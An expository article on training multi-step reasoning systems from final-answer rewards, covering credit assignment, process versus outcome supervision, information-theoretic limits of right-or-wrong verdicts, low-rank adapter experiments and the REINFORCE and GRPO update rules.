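# Training multi-step reasoning systems from the final answer alone: credit assignment and the demand for data

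## The basic setting: steps, answers and training signals

Many artificial intelligence systems work towards an answer in several steps. A language model solving an algebra problem writes several lines before it states a result, and a search system may look up one document and then another before it replies. Engineers can train such a system using only whether the final answer is right, which is called outcome supervision, or using signals about the individual steps, which is called process supervision. Outcome supervision is easy to provide when a computer can check answers, but it does not show which steps helped or hurt the result. Working out how much each step contributed is the credit assignment problem, and it can increase the number of examples or attempts needed for training. Researchers disagree about how large that increase is and whether step-level signals are worth the effort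 of producing them.

A step here is one unit of a system's work towards an answer. It can be a line of reasoning, the output of one module, or a call to an external tool such as a search engine. An attempt is one run on one problem, from question to final answer. Researchers also call an attempt a rollout, trajectory or episode.

### Two systems that work in steps

The simplest case is a question that needs two facts. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) presents a set of toy reading tasks built from a simulated world of people and objects. In one three-sentence story, John is in a playground, he picks up a football, and Bob goes to the kitchen. The question is where the football is. No single sentence contains the answer, so a system has to work out who holds the football and where that person is. The data set provides the right answer and marks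 the sentences needed to reach it, and a learner may use those marks or ignore them.

*End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) trained a network from questions and answers alone, without the marked sentences that an earlier design had learned from. Nothing in its training data identified the sentence about Bob as a distraction. The network stores each sentence as a list of numbers, compares the question with every stored sentence, and weights each sentence by how well it matches. It adds the weighted blend of sentences to its representation of the question and repeats the comparison, usually for three rounds in all, before a last layer picks the answer. Every operation in the network is smooth, so calculus gives the effect of a small change in any look-up on the final error.

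Present-day pipelines lack that convenience, because a search query is a discrete choice that can't be adjusted by small amounts. In *S3-R1* (Goel, Udathu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a query, reads the results, and decides whether to search again or answer. It may search up to five times and receives five documents each time.

The other standard case is a language model that writes out its reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from DeepSeek-AI, describes R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason almost entirely from feedback on whether its answers were correct. A template has the model write its reasoning before its answer. A program then compares the answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code against test cases. The model gets one reward for a correct answer and another for following the format, and neither depends on what the reasoning contains.

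These attempts can be very long. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment methods, Zhang (2026) puts a solution to a grade-school word problem at about 500 tokens (words or fragments of words) and one to a hard competition problem at 10,000 to 30,000 or more. Systems that use tools often run for 10 to 100 turns and produce over 100,000 tokens before anyone learns whether the task succeeded.

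### Minsky's problem

Marvin Minsky described this difficulty long before language models, in his 1961 essay "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence". He imagined a machine that learns from a Trainer who can recognise success and failure but need not know how to solve the problem. Chess and checkers suit such a Trainer because every game ends in a clear result. But each result follows from a vast number of internal decisions, and Minsky asked how to divide the credit for a win among them. He quoted Allen Newell, who doubted that "win, lose or draw" carried enough information about a whole game for a machine to learn anything in the time available.

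Minsky considered the obvious rule of dividing credit equally, so that each decision in a game of a million decisions gets a millionth of the credit. He thought this worked only where the decisions were more or less independent, and that machines built on that assumption were weak problem-solvers. His example was a program by Friedberg that was meant to learn to write short programs. It generated 64 instructions at random, ran them, and after each success favoured the individual instructions that had taken part. It learned some extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky's explanation was that credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that function together, so rewarding them one at a time misses what made the program work.

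He proposed several solutions. A designer can reward the completion of subgoals, so that success can be judged at each one, or set problems in a carefully graded order. A machine can also learn which situations tend to precede the Trainer's reward, and then reward itself on reaching them. Current methods still use all of these ideas.

A reward based only on the final answer does not distinguish the steps that helped from those that didn't. Goel and colleagues give the example of a model that runs three perfect searches, fails to combine the results, and receives a reward of zero, which counts against the searches as much as against the failed conclusion. *ABSeeker* (2026), a study of search agents, points out that an attempt that ends in the right answer may include false intermediate conclusions or steps that threw away useful evidence, and a reward of one credits these along with the steps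 that helped.

### What counts as supervising the process

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, gave the terms "outcome-based" and "process-based" their current use in work on language models. Outcome-based methods supervise the final result, while process-based methods supervise each step, including the last one, which states the answer. Process-based supervision can take three rather different forms, which provide different information and require different amounts of resources.

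One training signal is a set of worked solutions to imitate. Someone who can solve the problem writes down every step, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to those steps. Uesato and colleagues did this with the written solutions in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. Theorists study a simplified version. In the framework of *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025), an unknown rule *f* reads a string of symbols and adds one more, *T* times over, and the last symbol is the answer. Under outcome supervision the learner receives each question with only the last symbol, while under process supervision it receives all *T* symbols. In both cases the learner must predict the last symbol for a new question. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, compare the two kinds of supervision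 to learning mathematics from a master, either by reading only the finished results or by also watching the false starts and abandoned approaches behind them.

A training signal can also come from grades on the steps that the system itself writes. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) showed people a language model's solutions to competition-style mathematics problems and asked them to label each step positive, negative or neutral. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators only to mark the first major mistake, if there was one; all steps before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. Both teams used the labels to train a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of an attempt. An outcome reward model instead predicts whether the whole attempt is correct.

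Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) stress in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the supervision is separate from the reward model. They define outcome supervision as data in which each attempt has one total reward, and process supervision as data in which each step has its own reward. An engineer can use either kind of data to train a model that scores steps.

In the remaining form, a stronger model scores every token that the learner writes. This is a variety of distillation, the training of one model to match the outputs or word probabilities of another. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from an AI company, sets out the procedure. The student model makes an attempt of its own. The teacher model reads it and reports, for each token, how probable it would have found that token at that point. The score is

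log *q*(token | text so far) − log *π*(token | text so far),

where *q* is the teacher's probability and *π* the student's. It is positive if the teacher found the token more probable than the student did, and training then makes the token more likely. It is negative in the opposite case.

Such a score measures agreement with the teacher, which is not quite the same as correctness. Thinking Machines illustrate this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because the cubes melt. The student treated it as plain arithmetic. The teacher gave its lowest scores to the tokens that began the mistaken reasoning, but did not penalise the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, add that even a capable teacher can mislead once the student's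 text has gone wrong, and that a low score on one token does not identify a better one.

A training signal can describe an expert's steps or the learner's own, and the difference matters in practice. Thinking Machines compares imitation to watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but occur in positions that a novice seldom reaches. Song and Zheng cite the classical result behind this worry. If a learner errs at a small rate *ε* on the expert's path, its total loss over *T* steps can, in the worst case, exceed the expert's by an amount that grows as *εT*², because one mistake leads to unfamiliar positions where further mistakes are more likely. Grades and teacher scores apply to positions that the learner did reach, but a person or a model must judge new work as the learner changes.

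Readers therefore need to check how each paper uses the term "process supervision." Hanneke and colleagues prove results about worked steps, and Jia and colleagues prove results about rewards on steps. A theorem that one form greatly reduces the data needed would not contradict a theorem that the other reduces it only a little.

### Policy, value and advantage

The remaining terms come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its own behaviour. Lambert gives the general definitions in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models. These definitions become simpler when the only reward comes at the end.

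The policy *π*(*a* | *s*) is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next step *a*, where *s* is the situation so far, meaning the question and all the steps already taken. An attempt of *H* steps is the sequence *τ* = (*s*₁, *a*₁, *s*₂, *a*₂, …, *s*_H, *a*_H). Under outcome supervision with a right-or-wrong check, its reward *R*(*τ*) is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

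The value of a situation is the reward to expect from there if the policy carries on as usual:

*V*(*s*) = E[*R* | *s*],

where E denotes the average over all the ways in which the attempt might continue. With rewards of 1 and 0, this is simply the probability of ending with a correct answer. The advantage of a step compares the prospects after taking it with the policy's average prospects at that point:

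*A*(*s*, *a*) = E[*R* | *s*, *a*] − *V*(*s*).

Suppose half of all continuations of an unfinished solution reach the right answer, but 70 per cent do once the model has written a particular next line. That line has an advantage of 0.2, and a line that cut the chances to 30 per cent would have an advantage of −0.2.

These definitions give credit assignment an exact meaning. When a language model works without outside tools, the next situation is the old one with the new step added, so the advantage of a step equals the value after it minus the value before it. When the advantages are summed over a whole attempt, the intermediate values cancel, leaving *R* − *V*(*s*₁), the result of this attempt minus the policy's average result on the question. Assigning credit means dividing that difference among the steps. Only the final reward is observed, so a training method has to estimate the intermediate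 values or do without them. Policy-gradient methods, which make the steps of rewarded attempts more likely and those of unrewarded attempts less likely, differ mainly in whether and how they estimate these values.

A problem's pass rate is the share of attempts that end in a correct answer. It equals *V*(*s*₁), the value at the question, and the natural estimate is *c*/*n*, for *c* correct answers in *n* attempts. The pass rate differs from pass@*k*, which is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For a problem with pass rate *p*, pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

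An average pass rate can hide large differences between questions. Goel and colleagues tested an earlier search model, Search-R1, on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions. Its attempts were right 25.4 per cent of the time, and at least one of eight attempts was right on 40.8 per cent of the questions. If every question had had a pass rate of 25.4 per cent, the second figure would have been about 90 per cent. The model must therefore have succeeded fairly often on some questions and almost never on many others. When a model almost never answers a question correctly, outcome supervision gives it almost no rewards other than zero for that question.

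### Four ways to count data

A claim that one method needs less data than another can refer to at least four quantities: distinct problems, attempts per problem, labels on steps, and tokens generated. These quantities can differ widely within a single training run. In the R1-Zero run, each model update used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, which comes to about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 updates. The run passed through its question set only 1.6 times, which implies roughly 208,000 distinct questions. It used no step labels.

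| Source | Problems | Attempts per problem | Signals on steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* (R1-Zero) | about 208,000 | 16 on each pass | none |
| Thinking Machines | about 77,000 | 4 | a teacher's score on every token |
| Lightman and colleagues | 12,000 | about 6 labelled | 800,000 human labels |
| Uesato and colleagues | 530 | about 3 labelled | 9,856 human labels |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the two with human labels describe data for reward models, and Thinking Machines began with a student model that had already been trained to imitate solutions to 400,000 problems. Labelled attempts are also only a fraction of those a model generates. Lightman and colleagues generated many solutions with their model and had people label mainly the convincing wrong ones, because those labels would improve the reward model most.

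Tokens are a separate budget, because writing out attempts takes most of the computation in this kind of training. In *DUET* (2026), this budget depends on two decisions, which problems get attempts and how long each attempt may run. With half the tokens, its method gave a small model better results on mathematics than the standard method did with the full number. DeepSeek-AI instead raised the token budget, doubling the permitted length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 updates. Accuracy jumped, although the number of problems and attempts per update stayed the same.

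*Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) holds the total number of attempts fixed and varies how many each problem receives, according to its predicted pass rate. Few comparisons isolate one quantity this well. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that a model's open-ended writing improved as its training set grew from 1,000 to 3,000 to 5,000 prompts. The number of training rounds also rose, from 15 to 30 to 60, so the gain may come from the extra prompts, the extra computing or both, as the paper acknowledges.

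Theorists usually measure sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to reach a given accuracy with a given confidence. In the setting of Hanneke and colleagues, one example is one question with whatever supervision accompanies it. A worked solution of a thousand steps therefore counts once, the same as a bare answer, even though it contains a thousand symbols to learn from and may have cost far more to produce. Reducing the number of examples doesn't necessarily reduce the number of labels or the cost.

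### A ten-step example

A small artificial case makes these quantities easy to compare. A system answers each question in ten steps. Each step is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and the final answer is right only if all ten steps are. The pass rate is therefore

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

On a problem that needs ten correct steps, a system that gets each step right with an independent probability of 90% fails on almost two attempts in three. Outcome supervision gives one grade per attempt, while grading every step gives ten.

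Lightman and colleagues use the same multiplication to score a whole solution, taking the probability that each step is correct from their process reward model. The example is stricter than reality in assuming that any wrong step makes the final answer wrong. R1-Zero often goes back over its work, so a wrong step need not lead to a wrong answer, and models sometimes reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Treating the steps as independent is also a simplification, since misreading the question in the first line can spoil every line after it.

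## How much information a right-or-wrong verdict carries

Information theory offers a common unit for comparing one grade on the final answer with ten grades on the steps. One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. A result that an observer could mostly have predicted carries less, because it changes the observer's beliefs less. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the verdict on it carries on average

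*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. This quantity is the entropy of the verdict. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) finds its maximum by calculus: the slope of *H* is log₂((1 − *p*)/*p*), which is zero only at *p* = 0.5, where *H* is exactly one bit. If four of eight attempts at a problem succeed, each verdict carries 1.00 bit. If two succeed the figure is 0.81, and if only one does it is 0.54. The length of the attempt does not enter the formula, so a verdict on a 30,000-token proof carries no more than a verdict on a one-line sum.

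Several writers have argued from this formula that outcome supervision provides much less information than ordinary training on text for the same computation. The model wrote the attempt itself, so only the verdict adds information about the task, and it adds at most one bit. Producing the attempt takes computation roughly in proportion to its length, whereas ordinary training on text gives the model something to learn from at every token.

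That conclusion is about how much information the verdicts supply. How much a model learns also depends on how much of that information its training absorbs and how useful each bit is. The calculation of how much is supplied is fairly secure, and most of the disagreement is about the other two factors.

### Why the attempt's own text adds nothing

An attempt may contain thousands of tokens, and one update can change billions of weights, so a limit of one bit looks too low. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 technical post with John Schulman as lead author, gives a short proof of it. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the update after one attempt is a product,

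*G* = *S* × *Adv*.

*S* is the direction in which to move the weights to make this attempt more likely. *Adv* is the advantage of the whole attempt, a single number. The model and its attempt fix *S* between them, and the rule that decides which answers are right affects only *Adv*. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem, states that no calculation can add information that its inputs lack. It follows that

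*I*(*G*; *R* | history) ≤ *H*(*Adv*),

where *R* is the unknown reward rule and *I* is the amount by which knowing the update reduces uncertainty about that rule. If the advantage can take only *B* different values, the limit is log₂ *B* bits, however large the model.

*sft v rl* (2025), a blog post that collects researchers' responses to this claim, compares *S* to a long lever and the verdict to a small force on it. *S* determines which weights move, but the verdict is still a single number.

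Repeated attempts at one problem add even less than a bit each. In the post's toy model, the right answer is one hidden symbol, and *K* attempts produce *M* distinct answers. At most one of these can be right, so the verdicts can form only *M* + 1 patterns and reveal at most log₂(*M* + 1) bits about the symbol. Sixteen attempts reveal at most 4.1 bits, or 2.3 if they contain only four different answers. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* instead multiplies *H*(*p*) by the number of attempts, treating the verdicts as independent. This product measures how unpredictable the verdicts are, which can far exceed what they reveal about the answer to someone who sees which attempts agree.

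### The ten-step example in bits

The ten-step system from the previous section has a pass rate of 35 per cent, so the verdict on its answer carries 0.93 bits, close to the maximum of one bit. Each step is right with probability 0.9, so a verdict on one step carries 0.47 bits, and ten separate verdicts carry 4.7 bits.

The difference comes entirely from the wrong answers. A right answer shows that all ten steps were right, because in this example there is no other way to reach it. A wrong answer leaves 1,023 possible patterns of right and wrong steps. In about 60 per cent of failures exactly one step is wrong, but the verdict doesn't identify which one. *STRIDE* (2026) points out that real solutions with quite different errors also receive the same score.

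| | Ten steps | Fifty steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 35% | 0.5% |
| Verdict on the final answer | 0.93 bits | 0.05 bits |
| Position of the first wrong step, if any | 3.1 bits | 4.7 bits |
| Separate verdict on every step | 4.7 bits | 23 bits |

With fifty steps of the same reliability, the step verdicts carry about 500 times as much information as the verdict on the answer, compared with five times as much at ten steps. Lengthening the task hurts outcome supervision in two ways, since each attempt takes more computation and its verdict becomes easier to predict. The figure of 23 bits for the fifty step verdicts is generous because it assumes that the steps are independent. If they aren't, grades on later steps partly repeat the earlier ones. Annotators who mark only the first mistake, as Uesato and colleagues' annotators did, provide less than five bits even on the fifty-step task.

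The information from individual attempts also differs widely from the average of 0.05 bits. The fifty-step system succeeds about once in 194 attempts, and that success carries 7.6 bits, while each failure carries less than a hundredth of a bit. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) derives a related limit on the weight updates. It divides the average push that the reward gives the weights in some direction by the typical size of the push from one attempt, and proves that this ratio cannot exceed the square root of the pass rate. At a pass rate of 0.5 per cent, the ratio is at most 0.07, so training must average nearly 200 attempts before the signal is as large as the noise.

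### The comparison with next-token training

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates the gap. Language models choose each token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 to 100,000, so naming one token takes about 16 bits. Taking into account how common each token is lowers this to about 11 bits. Context makes the next token easier to predict, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits per token remain for most of pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. As a check, he divided the roughly 30 trillion bits that GPT-4's estimated trillion weights can hold by its estimated ten trillion tokens of training text, which also gives 3 bits per token. Thinking Machines Lab uses about 1 bit per token, but a threefold difference matters little here.

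Ord took 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for an attempt at a hard reasoning problem, so a verdict gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. Longer tasks give even less information per token. On a set of software and research tasks from the evaluator METR, OpenAI's o3 model could read and write up to 16 million tokens in total per task. Ord guessed that it wrote about a million of these, which means a verdict would give less than one bit per million tokens written. He concluded that moving from pretraining to training on verdicts cuts the information available per hour of computing by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

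Ord cautioned that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may fall well short of them under either kind of training. He added that partial scores could raise the limit for verdicts, and that some bits are more useful than others. Whether a model completed its task is nearly always relevant to that task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment matters very little. He accepted that these points could make the argument much weaker than it first seems, but thought a factor close to a million was too large to have no practical effect.

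In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord later connected this argument to measured performance. He estimated from OpenAI's published charts that raising a model's score on a mathematics competition from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, or 100 times as much computation when the model answers. He estimated more roughly that a gain that takes a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. He wrote that these poor returns are consistent with the shortage of information in right-or-wrong verdicts.

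A shortage of information per attempt only partly explains the pattern. A fixed shortage would multiply the computation needed for every gain by the same factor, which would not explain why returns diminish faster as training grows. Longer attempts could explain some of that. If the length of each attempt grows in proportion to the number already made, total computation rises with the square of that number, and a hundredfold increase in computation yields only ten times as many verdicts. That would double the number of tenfold increases needed for a given gain, whereas Ord's comparison with pretraining requires three times as many.

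### How the figure changes with the pass rate

Supervised training shows the learner a correct answer, which carries log₂(1/*p*) bits if the model would have produced a correct answer with probability *p*. *sft v rl* derives this expression after the researcher Ahmad Beirami raised the point. As success becomes rarer, a correct answer therefore carries more information, while a right-or-wrong verdict carries less.

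| Pass rate | Verdict on one attempt | Sight of one correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.00 bit | 1.0 bit |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 bits | 10.0 bits |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 bits | 16.6 bits |

A model that starts with a pass rate of 1 in 100,000 has to improve that rate tenfold five times to become reliable, and each verdict carries about half a bit or more only during the last tenfold improvement. Verdicts carry little information again as the pass rate approaches 100 per cent. Ord points out that this matters for products that must succeed more than 99 per cent of the time, because further training then has to use tasks that the model nearly always completes.

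On average, seeing the right answer carries at least as much information as a verdict on one guess, because anyone who has seen the answer can grade the guess. The two formulas seem to favour verdicts once the pass rate exceeds one half, but only because log₂(1/*p*) covers just the case in which the answer with probability *p* turns out to be right. A fair comparison averages over all the possible answers. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and these match their true chances of being right. Seeing the right answer then carries 1.49 bits on average, and a verdict on one guess carries 0.91. The right answer may be much harder to obtain, though, and *sft v rl* notes that if engineers find correct examples by sampling the model until it succeeds, the information per attempt falls back to the level of a verdict.

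*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a post on a personal blog, tested the contrast on about the simplest task possible, in which a small network had to memorise one value out of *N*. When shown the value, the network needed two training episodes regardless of *N*. With only a right-or-wrong reward, it needed 19 episodes for 10 values, 129 for 100 and 599 for 500, so the number of episodes grew roughly as *N* to the power 0.89. The test shows the gap at its widest because partial understanding doesn't help in memorising an arbitrary value. A trained language model has much more to build on when it works on reasoning problems.

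### The rank-1 adapter experiment

If training on verdicts supplies few bits, a small number of trainable weights should be enough to store them. Thinking Machines Lab tested this prediction with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small addition to them. Each weight matrix *W* becomes *W* + *γBA*, where *B* is tall and narrow, *A* is short and wide, and *γ* is a fixed scale. The rank is the number of columns in *B*. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, rank-1 LoRA trains 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

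The team trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on two sets of mathematics problems, using the correctness of the answer as the reward. They avoided the Qwen models because those had already been trained on data that improved their mathematics. At each rank they tried a range of learning rates, and even rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as training all the weights. A larger run on harder problems gave the same result. When the team trained models to imitate text instead, low-rank adapters matched full training at first but then fell behind, apparently because they had run out of capacity.

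"LoRA Without Regret" estimates that training on the MATH problem set provided about 320,000 bits of information, based on roughly 10,000 problems, 32 attempts at each, and one bit per attempt. The rank-1 adapter had 3 million weights, almost ten times the number of bits.

This is what the argument predicts, but much larger or smaller amounts of information would also fit the result. The post cites an estimate that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, which gives the smallest adapter room for about 6 million bits. Verdicts could have supplied ten times as much information as estimated and still have fitted. They may also have supplied much less, because the counting rule in *sft v rl* allows at most 5 bits for 32 attempts at one problem, or about 50,000 bits for the whole run. The experiment is weak evidence for any particular figure because it cannot distinguish 50,000 bits from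 3 million.

If the information in a reward determines how large an adapter must be, richer rewards should need larger adapters. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford student report by Gernitis, tested this by training a model of 1.7 billion weights with three kinds of reward: a verdict on the answer, a score for each step, and a teacher model's score for every token. Gernitis tried each reward with five adapter ranks and with full training. Rank-1 adapters matched full training in all three cases, within the noise. With verdicts, rank-1 adapters reached 55.0 per cent accuracy and full training reached 55.3. With teacher scores, the figures were 42.7 and 42.0.

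Small adapters therefore work even where the argument allows for far more information, so their success with verdicts cannot confirm that verdicts carry little information. Gernitis concluded that optimisation dynamics, rather than information, determine how large an adapter needs to be. The evidence for that stronger claim is thin. The report used one small model and 100 test problems, and the step-score runs later collapsed, so the figures for those runs come from their best point before that. Each run also made only 1,600 attempts of at most 1,536 tokens, which may not have been enough to exceed the capacity of even the smallest adapter.

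### A ceiling is not an estimate of learning

Results with much smaller adapters suggest that a model retains far less information than the limit allows. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) replaced the trainable matrices with a short list of trainable numbers, which fixed random matrices spread across the model. Training just 13 numbers (26 bytes) on verdicts raised the GSM8K score of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights from 76 to 91 per cent. Training 120 numbers raised it to 95 per cent. When the model was trained to imitate worked solutions instead, it reached only 83 per cent with 13 numbers and 84 per cent with 120.

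The run made about 90,000 attempts, four per problem on each of three passes through 7,500 problems. The verdicts could have carried up to 90,000 bits, while the 13 numbers in the finished update occupy 208 bits. The size of the improvement is less certain, because in the paper's other set of runs the same untrained model already scored 88.2 per cent on GSM8K, and training 13 numbers raised it only to 91.8. The average over six mathematics tests is more convincing, rising from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent with 13 trained numbers and to 55.2 with full training.

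In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) compressed trained updates to obtain a guarantee of accuracy on new problems. The guaranteed accuracy is the measured accuracy minus a penalty that grows roughly as √(*C*/*m*), where *C* is the size of the update in bits and *m* is the number of training problems. A small update has little room to memorise particular problems. The team trained a teacher on verdicts, trained a student with a tiny adapter to match it token by token, and then rounded each trained number to one of five levels. The student's updates were on average 14,796 times more compressible than the teacher's and kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 per cent of the student's measured accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database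 queries.

An update that takes very few bits to write down may still take a lot of information to find. When Zhu and colleagues trained the tiny adapter on verdicts, without a teacher, the guarantees were 15 per cent lower on average. The teacher's signal on every token helped the student find such a short update.

### Whether the bits are equally useful

Counting bits treats the wording of a solution and its correctness alike. Morris and colleagues argue that verdicts have an advantage because they help a model tell the two apart. When a model imitates a worked solution, nothing in the data separates the features that made the solution succeed from accidents of phrasing, so the model has to store both. Outcome supervision provides little useful information, but the reward distinguishes it from the rest. Features that affect success vary with the reward and irrelevant ones do not, so over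 many fresh attempts the relevant signal accumulates while the rest averages out.

A correct solution carries log₂(1/*p*) bits about how to succeed, where *p* is the probability that an attempt succeeds. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, that is 6.6 bits, even if the solution's text runs to 10,000 tokens and thousands of bits. Much of the information in next-token training is therefore about something other than the task. Gernitis's results fit this explanation. The teacher's scores were by far the densest signal, yet they produced lower accuracy than plain verdicts after the same number of updates, because they rewarded resemblance to the teacher instead of correct answers.

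Well-aimed bits would also explain how quickly models can improve. In Gernitis's verdict runs, accuracy rose from 37.5 to about 52 per cent after 1,600 attempts. The verdicts on those attempts can have carried at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes. That is too little to teach a model algebra, but it can be enough to make a model favour methods it already knows and uses only some of the time. Before training, this model solved 30 per cent of problems with one sampled attempt and 54 per cent with at least one of four, so it could already apply many of the right methods.

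The same explanation implies that verdicts are efficient when the desired behaviour is close to what the model already does, which is more likely with a strong starting model. They are impractical for teaching a language or a large body of facts from scratch, because that requires far more bits and early attempts almost never succeed. Thinking Machines Lab notes that in the extreme case, where the initial policy never earns any reward, the entropy of the advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Morris and colleagues found that larger models need smaller updates, and that Qwen models need fewer trained parameters than Llama models, possibly because Qwen's pretraining included similar problems.

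Ord offered a slightly different explanation of how reinforcement learning succeeds with so little information. He suggested that it teaches narrow skills in great depth, and that the shortage of information limits the range of skills it teaches. Pretraining on text about everything improved abilities that nobody had aimed at, and he expected this to happen less with training on selected tasks. He presented this as a hypothesis. The guarantees of Zhu and colleagues do not test it, since they cover only new problems of the same kind as the training problems.

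### Getting more than one bit from an attempt

The one-bit limit depends on the choice of reward and algorithm. *sft v rl* shows that a yes-or-no reward on each of *T* steps can carry up to *T* bits, and carries all *T* when the steps are independent and each is equally likely to be right or wrong. A graded score for the whole attempt also raises the limit. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

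A richer score can even make learning worse. In the memorisation experiment, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* also tried rewarding guesses for being close to the target. The network then took 7,004 episodes to learn one value out of 10, compared with 19 under a right-or-wrong verdict, and had not learned one out of 100 when the run stopped at 10,000 episodes. The paper attributes this to the network getting stuck on guesses that earned partial credit. One toy task with one setting of the reward cannot show how common this is, but it does show that a score that can carry more information does not always speed up learning.

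The environment often returns more than a score. A program that fails its tests may also produce an error message or a record of its execution, but a policy-gradient update on the verdict uses neither. Thinking Machines Lab therefore limits its claim to policy-gradient methods and notes that an algorithm trained to predict the environment's responses might extract much more information from each attempt.

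*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) shows the model such feedback on its attempt, then trains the same model to match the resulting judgement without seeing the feedback. The model can therefore start learning before its first success, when verdicts alone would give it nothing to learn from. The paper reports that this method found solutions to hard questions significantly faster. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) states the assumption behind such methods, that the model must do at least as well with the feedback as without it. An error message that the model cannot interpret would not meet that condition, however many bits it contained.

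## How one reward is spread over every step of an attempt

The standard methods for learning from final answers score each attempt with one number and use it to adjust the probability of every step. A short calculus derivation gives this rule and shows that it raises the pass rate on average. An update from a single attempt can still credit most of the steps wrongly, so training has to average over enough attempts for these errors to cancel out, and longer tasks require more attempts.

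### The policy-gradient update

Training aims to raise the average reward,

*J* = Σ *p*(*τ*) *R*(*τ*),

where the sum runs over all possible attempts *τ*, and *p*(*τ*) is the probability that the policy produces each one. The gradient ∇*J* is the change in the model's weights that increases *J* fastest. There are far too many possible attempts to add up directly, but Lambert sets out the usual way round this. The slope of a logarithm gives ∇*p* = *p* ∇log *p*, so

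∇*J* = Σ *p*(*τ*) *R*(*τ*) ∇log *p*(*τ*) = E[*R*(*τ*) ∇log *p*(*τ*)].

This is an average over the policy's own attempts, so a sample of attempts is enough to estimate it. The probability of an attempt is a product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

∇*J* = E[*R*(*τ*) × (∇log *π*(*a*₁ | *s*₁) + … + ∇log *π*(*a*_H | *s*_H))].

Each term in the inner brackets is the change to the weights that makes one step more likely. The system makes an attempt, receives the reward, and changes its weights in proportion to the sum of these terms multiplied by the reward. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

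REINFORCE never differentiates the reward, so a check that returns only 0 or 1 is enough. Search results and other tool outputs also affect how probable an attempt is, but they don't depend on the model's weights, so they add nothing to the gradient. REINFORCE can therefore train a model that chooses discrete search queries. The drawback is that the same reward multiplies every step's term in the gradient.

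Most versions subtract a number *b*, called a baseline, from the reward before multiplying. This leaves the average update unchanged as long as *b* does not depend on the step taken. The probabilities of all possible next steps always add up to one, so their slopes add up to zero:

Σ *π* ∇log *π* = Σ ∇*π* = 0.

Multiplying zero by *b* still gives zero. The choice of baseline affects only how much individual updates vary around the average.

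### Group relative policy optimization

Earlier methods usually took the baseline from a critic, a second model that predicts the final reward from each point in an attempt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that a critic is typically about as large as the policy, and that it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score. The paper introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no critic. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same question and uses their mean reward as the baseline. The advantage of attempt *i* is

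*A*_i = (*r*_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

and every token in the attempt receives this same value. The original experiments sampled 64 attempts per question, and R1-Zero later used 16.

If six of 16 attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each token in a correct attempt receives an advantage of 1.29 and each token in a wrong one receives −0.77. If only one attempt is correct, each of its tokens receives 3.87 and every other token receives −0.26.

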